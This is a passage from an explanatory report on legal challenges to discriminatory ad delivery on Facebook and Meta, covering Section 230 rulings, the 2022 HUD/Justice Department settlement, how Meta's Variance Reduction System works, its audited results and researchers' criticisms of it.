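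The Justice Department filed a statement in *Onuoha v. Facebook (N.D. Cal.)* on the same day, also arguing against Facebook's immunity. The case ended in March 2019 with the settlement that restricted ad targeting, so it produced no ruling on delivery. In *Amicus brief on discrimination and Facebook's Ad Platform*, Rieke, Duarte and Koepke describe Upturn's next brief, which made similar points about financial ads in *Opiotennione v. Facebook*. That case produced no ruling on delivery either, because a judge dismissed it in October 2020 on the grounds that the plaintiffs had not shown that they were harmed.

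When Upturn (2021) filed its brief in *Liapes v. Facebook*, a case about insurance ads, it could draw on the audit. It told the court about the bodybuilding and cosmetics ads and how quickly the skew had appeared. It also cited an old Facebook help page as an admission that the system steers ads towards men when men respond to them. But the sentence it quoted is weaker evidence of the platform's own role, because it is about price. Facebook would spend more of the budget on men if there were "more and cheaper opportunities" among them.

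Upturn went on to argue that third-party content was "almost entirely irrelevant" to the delivery claim. This is an overstatement, because changing the image in the audit moved the audience from mostly women to mostly men, and the image came from the advertiser. It is more accurate to say that the ad's content affects how the algorithm behaves but has no bearing on whether the ad is lawful. A bodybuilding ad, for example, is legal no matter who sees it.

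### When the advertiser asks for clicks

The question is harder when the advertiser chooses the goal. Suppose an employer targets everyone and asks for clicks, and the platform's click predictions skew the audience towards men. The platform can argue that it did what the employer asked, using a tool that works the same way for every ad and learned its predictions from users' behaviour.

Datta, Datta and colleagues argued in 2018 that a platform can lose its Section 230 immunity if it directs ads towards or away from a protected group without explicit instructions from the advertiser. Under this test, the platform in the example could lose its immunity, because the advertiser asked for clicks and did not ask it to target men.

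Imana, Korolova and Heidemann left this question open in their 2021 study of job ads. The employer could, after all, have picked another objective, even if it can't control how the algorithm pursues the one it picked.

The material-contribution test seems to favour the plaintiff slightly. The delivery would be unlawful because of the link between sex and the chance of seeing the job, and the platform's model supplies that link. But *Roommates.com* protects neutral tools that people can use for lawful or unlawful ends, and a tool for getting clicks sounds like one. A court would probably want to know whether the model used sex, or a close proxy for it, as an input. If it did, the tool would be much harder to call neutral. If the model only learned from clicks, a court could reasonably go either way. Outside audits can't settle which of these is true, but the platform's defence that it was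 following instructions is weakest when the advertiser asks only for reach.

### Vargas: targeting tools

The first major ruling came in a housing case about Facebook's targeting tools. Rosemarie Vargas, a disabled Hispanic single mother in New York, alleged that Facebook let advertisers exclude people like her from housing ads. Judge William Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the case in his *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss with Prejudice* (2021). He found that Vargas and the other plaintiffs lacked standing, the personal injury required to sue in federal court. He added that Section 230 would bar the claims anyway, because advertisers didn't have to use the tools and could use them lawfully.

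In *Vargas v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), a divided Ninth Circuit panel reversed both findings. The majority held that Facebook was a "co-developer" of content because it had created the categories, decided which users belonged in them and given housing advertisers menus for excluding people. In its view, offering the tools to all kinds of advertisers did not make them neutral, particularly as Facebook promoted them with success stories from a housing developer and an estate agency.

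This reasoning is hard to apply to delivery because it depends on tools that advertisers used to exclude people, whereas Korolova's audits found skew when the advertiser excluded nobody. The ruling is also unpublished, so it does not bind later courts. In *Uh-Oh, the Ninth Circuit Is Messing Again With Its Roommates Ruling*, the law professor Eric Goldman criticised the "co-developer" language for opening a "Pandora's box" of ways around Section 230.

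On standing, *Vargas* is more useful to someone challenging delivery. Vargas and a white friend searched Facebook's Marketplace side by side using the same criteria, and the friend received more housing ads in the areas Vargas wanted. Orrick faulted Vargas for not identifying the ads she had missed. The Ninth Circuit majority thought this unreasonable because her complaint was that Facebook had hidden those ads. It also mentioned her claims that "an ad-delivery algorithm" had restricted access to ads. The dissenting judge objected that the friend might have seen only free listings, which don't go through the ad system, and that there may have been no suitable housing to advertise.

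Other courts have been stricter. In *Opiotennione v. Bozzuto*, a plaintiff sued property managers who had allegedly used Facebook's tools to keep older people from seeing their ads. Unlike Vargas, she named the apartment complexes, but a federal court in Maryland dismissed the case in 2021 for lack of standing, and the Fourth Circuit affirmed in 2025. Whether a person can sue in federal court over an ad she never saw may therefore depend on where she lives.

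The Supreme Court declined to hear Meta's appeal in *Vargas* in February 2024. Law360's *Vargas et al v. Facebook, Inc* reported that the case appeared headed for discovery, when each side must hand over evidence.

### Liapes: targeting and delivery

Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old woman looking for life insurance, alleged that insurers had used Facebook's tools to exclude women and older people, and that Facebook's delivery algorithm relied heavily on age and gender even when the insurer had excluded nobody. Her complaint cited the 2019 audit to support the second claim.

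In September 2023 the California Court of Appeal allowed the plaintiff in *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc.* to proceed with her case. The court followed *Roommates.com* and *Vargas* on the targeting tools and extended the same reasoning to delivery. It thought the algorithm made Facebook "more akin to a content developer" because the algorithm gathers data about users and sends them ads according to their characteristics.

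The published appellate opinion supports Korolova's position on delivery, but it doesn't really explain what content Facebook develops when it shows an insurer's unaltered ad to one person and not another. The court also had to assume that the algorithm used age and gender, because Liapes alleged it; the audit had not established this. That allegation was essential to her case because California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, unlike the federal housing and employment laws, generally requires intentional discrimination.

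Meta petitioned the California Supreme Court for review, arguing that the Court of Appeal had endorsed a "limitless view of liability", according to MediaPost's *Recent Ruling Against Meta Threatens Ad Targeting, Tech Industry Warns*. In a supporting letter, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE, 2023) argued that with so many users, advertisers and auctions, some correlation between delivery and protected traits is probably inevitable. The worry about liability for every skewed ad is fair, but it is a reason to define discrimination carefully and doesn't show that Section 230 applies. Goldman (2023), in *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?*, objected that the court had treated publishing an ad as if it were selling something in a shop. This objection is more relevant to whether Section 230 applies, because the law protects publishing and not retail.

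### Equal Rights Center v. Meta: delivery alone

In its *Complaint* (2025), the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, alleges that Meta itself steers for-profit colleges' ads disproportionately to Black users and public colleges' ads to white users, as the 2024 education audit found. The group sued under the District of Columbia's human rights and consumer protection laws, and its claims do not involve the targeting tools.

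Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia let the whole case proceed in July 2025 (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*). On Section 230, Williams relied on the third part of the *Barnes* test. Another judge of the same court had concluded in 2024, in a different case against Meta, that Section 230 gives immunity only for harms arising from particular third-party content. Williams found that the alleged harm came "solely" from Meta's steering of the colleges' ads by race, and that the Center was not complaining about anything in the ads themselves.

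Williams held in a footnote that a "but-for" connection is not enough for immunity, so a platform is not protected merely because it would have nothing to steer without the colleges' ads. This limit is sensible, since almost everything a social media company does depends in some way on what other people post, and the company would otherwise be immune for nearly all of it.

The order matches Korolova's argument more closely than *Vargas* or *Liapes* does. Williams needed to find only that the claim was about something Meta did itself, not that Meta had helped to write or develop an ad. But Meta had not asked the court to depart from the 2024 standard, and Williams wrote that a defendant "might" make the but-for objection. The order also did not address the reasoning of *Force* and *M.P.* that choosing an audience is part of publishing, and a higher court would have to do so.

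The part of the law a plaintiff sues under may also matter. Meta wanted Williams to apply the part of the human rights law that bans publishing discriminatory ads, but Williams applied the part that guarantees equal enjoyment of a business's services, treating personalised advertising as the service. In housing cases, the Fair Housing Act's ban on publishing discriminatory ads applies most directly to publishers, so claims under it are the easiest for Section 230 to block. A claim that the platform made housing unavailable, or chose an audience by race, stands a better chance. The Center's claim that Meta misdescribed its ad system to users is safer still, because Meta made those statements itself.

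The order is an early ruling by a local trial court, which had to accept the Center's allegations as true, and it doesn't bind other courts. In *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* (2025), David Brody, who formerly led the legal team that developed the case, called it one of the few to focus solely on delivery. The case was pending when he wrote in November 2025, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc* lists it as ongoing.

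Two 2026 rulings in lawsuits about harm to young users also help plaintiffs, although neither involved ads. In April, the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a claim about Instagram's addictive features because the alleged harm came from the platform's design and not its content, according to Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026). In August, the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's early appeal of a trial judge's decision to reject part of its Section 230 defence, in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). The court reasoned that the section "merely provides a defense to liability" (quoted in MLex's *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity*, 2026) and does not give a company a right to avoid being sued. In federal courts in the western states, a platform that loses on Section 230 at the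 outset will therefore usually have to go through discovery before it can appeal, and a plaintiff could use discovery to learn what data the delivery algorithm uses.

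## What have regulators made platforms change, and did it work?

Under a 2022 settlement with the federal government, Meta built software that adjusts the delivery of housing ads by race and gender. No court has yet decided whether skewed ad delivery is unlawful. The case that led to the settlement began before Korolova and her co-authors published their first audit of Facebook.

### The 2019 charge

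HUD filed a complaint against Facebook in August 2018 and charged the company on 28 March 2019, days before the audit appeared. Much of the charge was about targeting tools, but HUD treated delivery as a separate phase, in which Facebook "alone, not the advertiser" picks the audience.

HUD alleged in its *Charge of Discrimination* that Facebook used sex, and close proxies for other protected traits, to decide who would see a housing ad and how much each showing would cost. An advertiser who wanted a broad audience might therefore not get one. If the advertiser then targeted the missing group, Facebook's system might still withhold the ad because it predicted that those users wouldn't engage. HUD argued that this worked just like an advertiser excluding people on purpose. Among other provisions, it cited its regulation on the choice of "media or locations" for housing ads.

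HUD described no experiment on ad delivery in its charge, and the charge's footnotes cite only Facebook's own web pages. Facebook said it was "surprised", and a spokesperson said talks broke down because HUD demanded user data "without adequate safeguards", according to Axios' *HUD files charges against Facebook over ad discrimination* (2019). Facebook also said HUD had "no evidence" about its delivery system, a claim that became harder to maintain after the audit found racial skew in identically targeted housing ads.

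It is hard to document how much the audit influenced what followed. HUD did not cite it in the charge, and the settlement does not mention it. The best evidence is Meta's own 2023 paper on its new system, *Toward fairness in personalized ads*. In it, Meta wrote that outside researchers began raising concerns about delivery around the time of its 2019 targeting settlement, and described several years of work on fairness in its ads. The paper's first listed author, Miranda Bogen, had also co-written the 2019 audit.

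### The 2022 settlement

In April 2019 Facebook chose to have a federal court hear the charge, which meant the Justice Department would have to sue. The two sides agreed to postpone the deadline while they negotiated, and the department filed both its complaint and the settlement on 21 June 2022.

The Justice Department alleged that Meta had engaged in disparate treatment by designing algorithms that relied on users' protected traits. It also alleged disparate impact, saying that the algorithms affected users differently depending on their group. In its account of the complaint, the department said that Meta's delivery algorithms caused the audience that saw a housing ad to differ from the audience eligible to see it.

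The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to keep its existing limits on the targeting of housing ads and to stop using Special Ad Audience, a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing customers. Meta also paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum but trivial for a company of its size. The most important requirement was to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which would bring the audience that saw a housing ad closer to the audience eligible to see it. The settlement would have lapsed at the end of 2022 if the two sides had failed to agree on numerical targets, but they reached an agreement, which extended the settlement to four years.

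Meta denied liability, and the judge approved the settlement without deciding any issue of fact or law beyond the court's power to hear the case. Future plaintiffs therefore can't cite it as authority that the Fair Housing Act covers ad delivery or that Section 230 doesn't protect platforms from such claims. The department referred to "unlawful algorithmic bias" when it announced the targets, but that was its own view, not a court ruling. The settlement is more useful as practical evidence, because Meta will find it hard to argue that a platform can't measure and adjust delivery by race and gender after doing so itself.

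### How the VRS works

The system starts with a baseline called the eligible ratio, which is a demographic group's share of all the ad impressions (showings of any ad) that the eligible audience received over the previous 30 days. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are eligible to see an apartment ad, and over those 30 days the men received 3,000 impressions and the women received 6,000. The eligible ratio for women is 6,000 / 9,000, or about 0.67, even though women are half of the audience. The ratio is weighted by impressions because people who use Facebook more have more chances to see any particular ad.

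Once the ad is running, the system calculates a delivery ratio for each group, which is the group's share of the impressions of that one ad. It then combines the two ratios into a single number:

Variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Imana and colleagues give an example in which the eligible ratio is 0.5 for both men and women, but the delivery ratio is 0.4 for men and 0.6 for women. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%, so the system would have to move a tenth of the impressions from women to men to match the baseline. For race, the sum covers Black, Hispanic, white and all other users. Meta takes gender from users' profiles but has to estimate race from surnames and ZIP codes, and it adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

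To reduce the variance, the system applies a multiplier to the ad's bid, which changes the ad's chances of winning the auction. In the earlier example, an ad with a bid of 2 and a quality score of 0.01 lost to a rival with a total value of 0.05. The user had a predicted 1% chance of clicking, so the ad's total value was only 0.03. With a multiplier of 2.5 (an illustrative figure), its value would be 2 × 2.5 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06, and it would win. The click prediction stays the same, but the multiplier offsets its effect. After every batch of impressions, the system measures the variance again and can change its strategy.

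The model that chooses the adjustments receives a summary of the content and ads the user has interacted with, along with the latest variance figures for the ad, but not the user's race or gender. Meta concedes that these summaries probably correlate somewhat with demographic traits. Without that correlation, the system could hardly tell which users to favour. Removing gender from a platform's click predictions won't necessarily remove the skew either, because the remaining data can still correlate with gender. Meta has been taking protected traits out of the models that deliver housing, job and credit ads, but it acknowledges that such steps may not eliminate the differences in outcomes.

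Meta designed the VRS to reduce variance whatever its cause, including competition from other advertisers and chance. It targets more causes than Korolova's audits provide evidence for, since the audits held competition constant.

Meta also had reservations about the baseline it had agreed to. The eligible ratio does not reflect how interested each group is in an ad, and Meta asked whether a platform should still distribute job ads evenly if one group is much less interested in the work. It also warned that advertisers might move to platforms without such safeguards.

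### Targets and results

The settlement does not require low variance for every ad. It sets targets for coverage, meaning the percentage of housing ads whose variance is below a given limit. An outside reviewer checks the figures every four months. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports the results for May to August 2024:

| Housing ads and variance limit | Gender: target | Gender: result | Race: target | Race: result |
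|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 impressions, 10% limit | 90.2% | 93.7% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| At least 300 impressions, 5% limit | 78.3% | 86.3% | 56.8% | 64.0% |
| Over 1,000 impressions, 10% limit | 91.7% | 95.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Over 1,000 impressions, 5% limit | 84.5% | 89.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, although about one in seven of the ads with over 1,000 impressions still had a racial variance above 10%.

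Guidehouse's coverage figures matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse calculated them from totals that Meta had supplied. It also tested Meta's method on artificial data and found that the results depend on how confident Meta must be before it assigns a user to a racial group. It considered Meta's threshold of 50% reasonable. Meta proposed Guidehouse as reviewer and pays its fees, with the Justice Department's consent. Imana and colleagues consider the reviewer's lack of access to Meta's internal data a bigger problem. Guidehouse also ran no test ads, so it had little means of checking whether Meta's totals were right.

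### An independent test

Imana, Korolova and two colleagues published their own test in 2025. They needed to run the same ad with and without the VRS, but advertisers must declare housing ads or risk having them rejected. They therefore used ads unrelated to housing and declared one copy of each as a housing ad, which switched the VRS on.

The experiments used six ads: one for a hair product, one for golf, two for colleges, one for insurance and one for a financial product. The audiences were lists of 30,000 North Carolina voters, balanced by race and gender, and each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. Each ad had three repetitions for race and three for gender, making 36 paired experiments in total.

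Without the VRS, racial variance was above 10% in all 18 race experiments. With it, variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The gender experiments are less informative because gender variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 without the VRS.

On average, switching the VRS on also reduced an ad's reach, the number of different people who saw it, by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. These figures largely measure the same effect, since the budget was fixed. Meta can collect the same $20 either way, while the advertiser reaches fewer people and never learns that the VRS is the reason.

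Meta also applies the VRS to job and credit ads, but voluntarily and without public targets. The researchers tested this by declaring the hair ad as a job or credit ad. Its audience was 60–65% Black without the VRS, 43–44% when they declared it as a housing ad, and 55–60% when they declared it as a job or credit ad. In the job and credit tests, the variance stayed above 10%. The researchers tested one ad on three audiences, so the results can't show how the VRS performs on job ads in general, but they suggest that Meta did less where it had no legal obligation.

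### How reliable is the test?

The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads that ran with the VRS, which gave 42% Black and 58% white. This method is somewhat circular, because the ads would have been close to their own average, and so looked compliant, even if the system had consistently delivered the wrong mix. As a check, the researchers counted the voters on their lists whom Meta had matched to real accounts, of whom about 43% were Black and 57% white. That makes a large error unlikely, although Meta's baseline, unlike a count of accounts, gives more weight to people who see more ads.

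The researchers also ran the two copies of each ad on different audiences so that the copies wouldn't compete with each other. Rival advertisers might therefore have wanted one audience more than the other, which was not a concern in the earlier paired-ad audits. Such a difference in demand is unlikely to explain the whole pattern for race, given the three repetitions on random samples, but the averages for reach and cost are less reliable. To save money, the researchers also didn't check their results by reversing the regions they used to infer race.

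Declaring an ad as housing may do more than switch on the VRS. Meta has been removing protected traits from the models that deliver housing ads, which could also change who sees them. This removal probably explains little of the fall in racial variance, because Meta was doing the same for job and credit ads, and the variance stayed high when the researchers labeled their ads as job or credit ads. But it could explain some of the lost reach if it made the predictions less accurate.

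### What the targets miss

Imana and colleagues also criticised the terms of the settlement because Meta could meet them without giving more people access to housing ads. The targets count impressions, not people. If 100 men each see an ad once and a single woman sees it 100 times, the delivery ratio is 50:50. If the baseline is also 50:50, the variance is zero.

Every ad above the minimum size also counts equally towards coverage, so Meta could in principle meet the targets with small ads and leave the largest ones uncorrected. To estimate the possible effect, the researchers used data on about 33,000 political ads as a stand-in for housing ads. The 10% target for race allows 19% of ads to exceed the limit. If those were the largest 19%, they would account for 78.9% of all impressions.

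There is no evidence that Meta does this. The company expected the VRS to work better on ads with many impressions because the system has more chances to adjust them, and Guidehouse's figures are slightly better for ads with over 1,000 impressions. But an ad with a million impressions is in the same category as one with 1,001, so the published figures can't rule it out. Imana and colleagues recommended separate targets for ads of different sizes, which would be an easy fix.

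The targets also permit "levelling down", in which the gap closes only because the better-served group sees fewer ads. The hair ad showed signs of this in four of its six experiments, where both groups had lower reach with the VRS than without it. This is probably the most serious criticism of the settlement, because a person looking for a flat gains nothing when someone else also misses the ad.

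### A simpler alternative

To find out whether the loss of reach was unavoidable, the researchers split the $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, aimed separately at white men, white women, Black men and Black women. They compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign using the VRS. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in each racial and gender group, at a lower cost per person.

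This suggests that the VRS is an inefficient way to balance an audience, but Meta may not be able to simply adopt the alternative. Splitting the budget equally between groups does not guarantee equal impressions, because some groups cost more to reach. Most advertisers also don't know the race of the people they want to reach, so Meta would have to estimate it and divide the money itself.

Assigning each user to a campaign by race would explicitly use a protected trait, which could lead to a claim of disparate treatment. Imana and colleagues don't resolve this legal problem. The VRS partly avoids it because it never gives the bidding model an individual's race. Legal caution, and not just poor design, may therefore explain some of the system's complexity.

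### After the settlement

The settlement took effect on 27 June 2022 and expired as scheduled four years later, on 27 June 2026. The settlement no longer requires Meta to run the VRS, and it is unclear whether the company still does. The government's promise not to sue over the same matters ended at the same time. The government could bring a new case about Meta's more recent conduct, but that is unlikely while federal agencies are abandoning disparate-impact claims.

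Public evidence of how the system performed stops well before the settlement ended. The Justice Department's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by Guidehouse, the latest from late 2024, but the settlement called for several more.

In mid-2025 the VRS covered housing, job and credit ads and addressed only race and gender, according to *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an Upturn explainer written with feedback from Korolova and Imana. Meta had planned to add insurance and other financial products from January 2025, but the explainer does not list them. The VRS also did not cover education ads, which is one reason the Equal Rights Center's lawsuit over college ads matters.

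Ebadolahi argues that a better system would cover all of these categories, count people instead of impressions, and set goals that don't depend on earlier ad delivery. The VRS's goals do depend on earlier delivery, because its baseline uses the previous month's impressions.

### Europe

Meta extended its limits on targeting housing, job and credit ads to the European Union. But when it described removing protected traits from delivery models in 2023, it mentioned only users in the United States and Canada. European users therefore had a remedy that restricted advertisers but did less about delivery, the kind Korolova and her co-authors consider inadequate.
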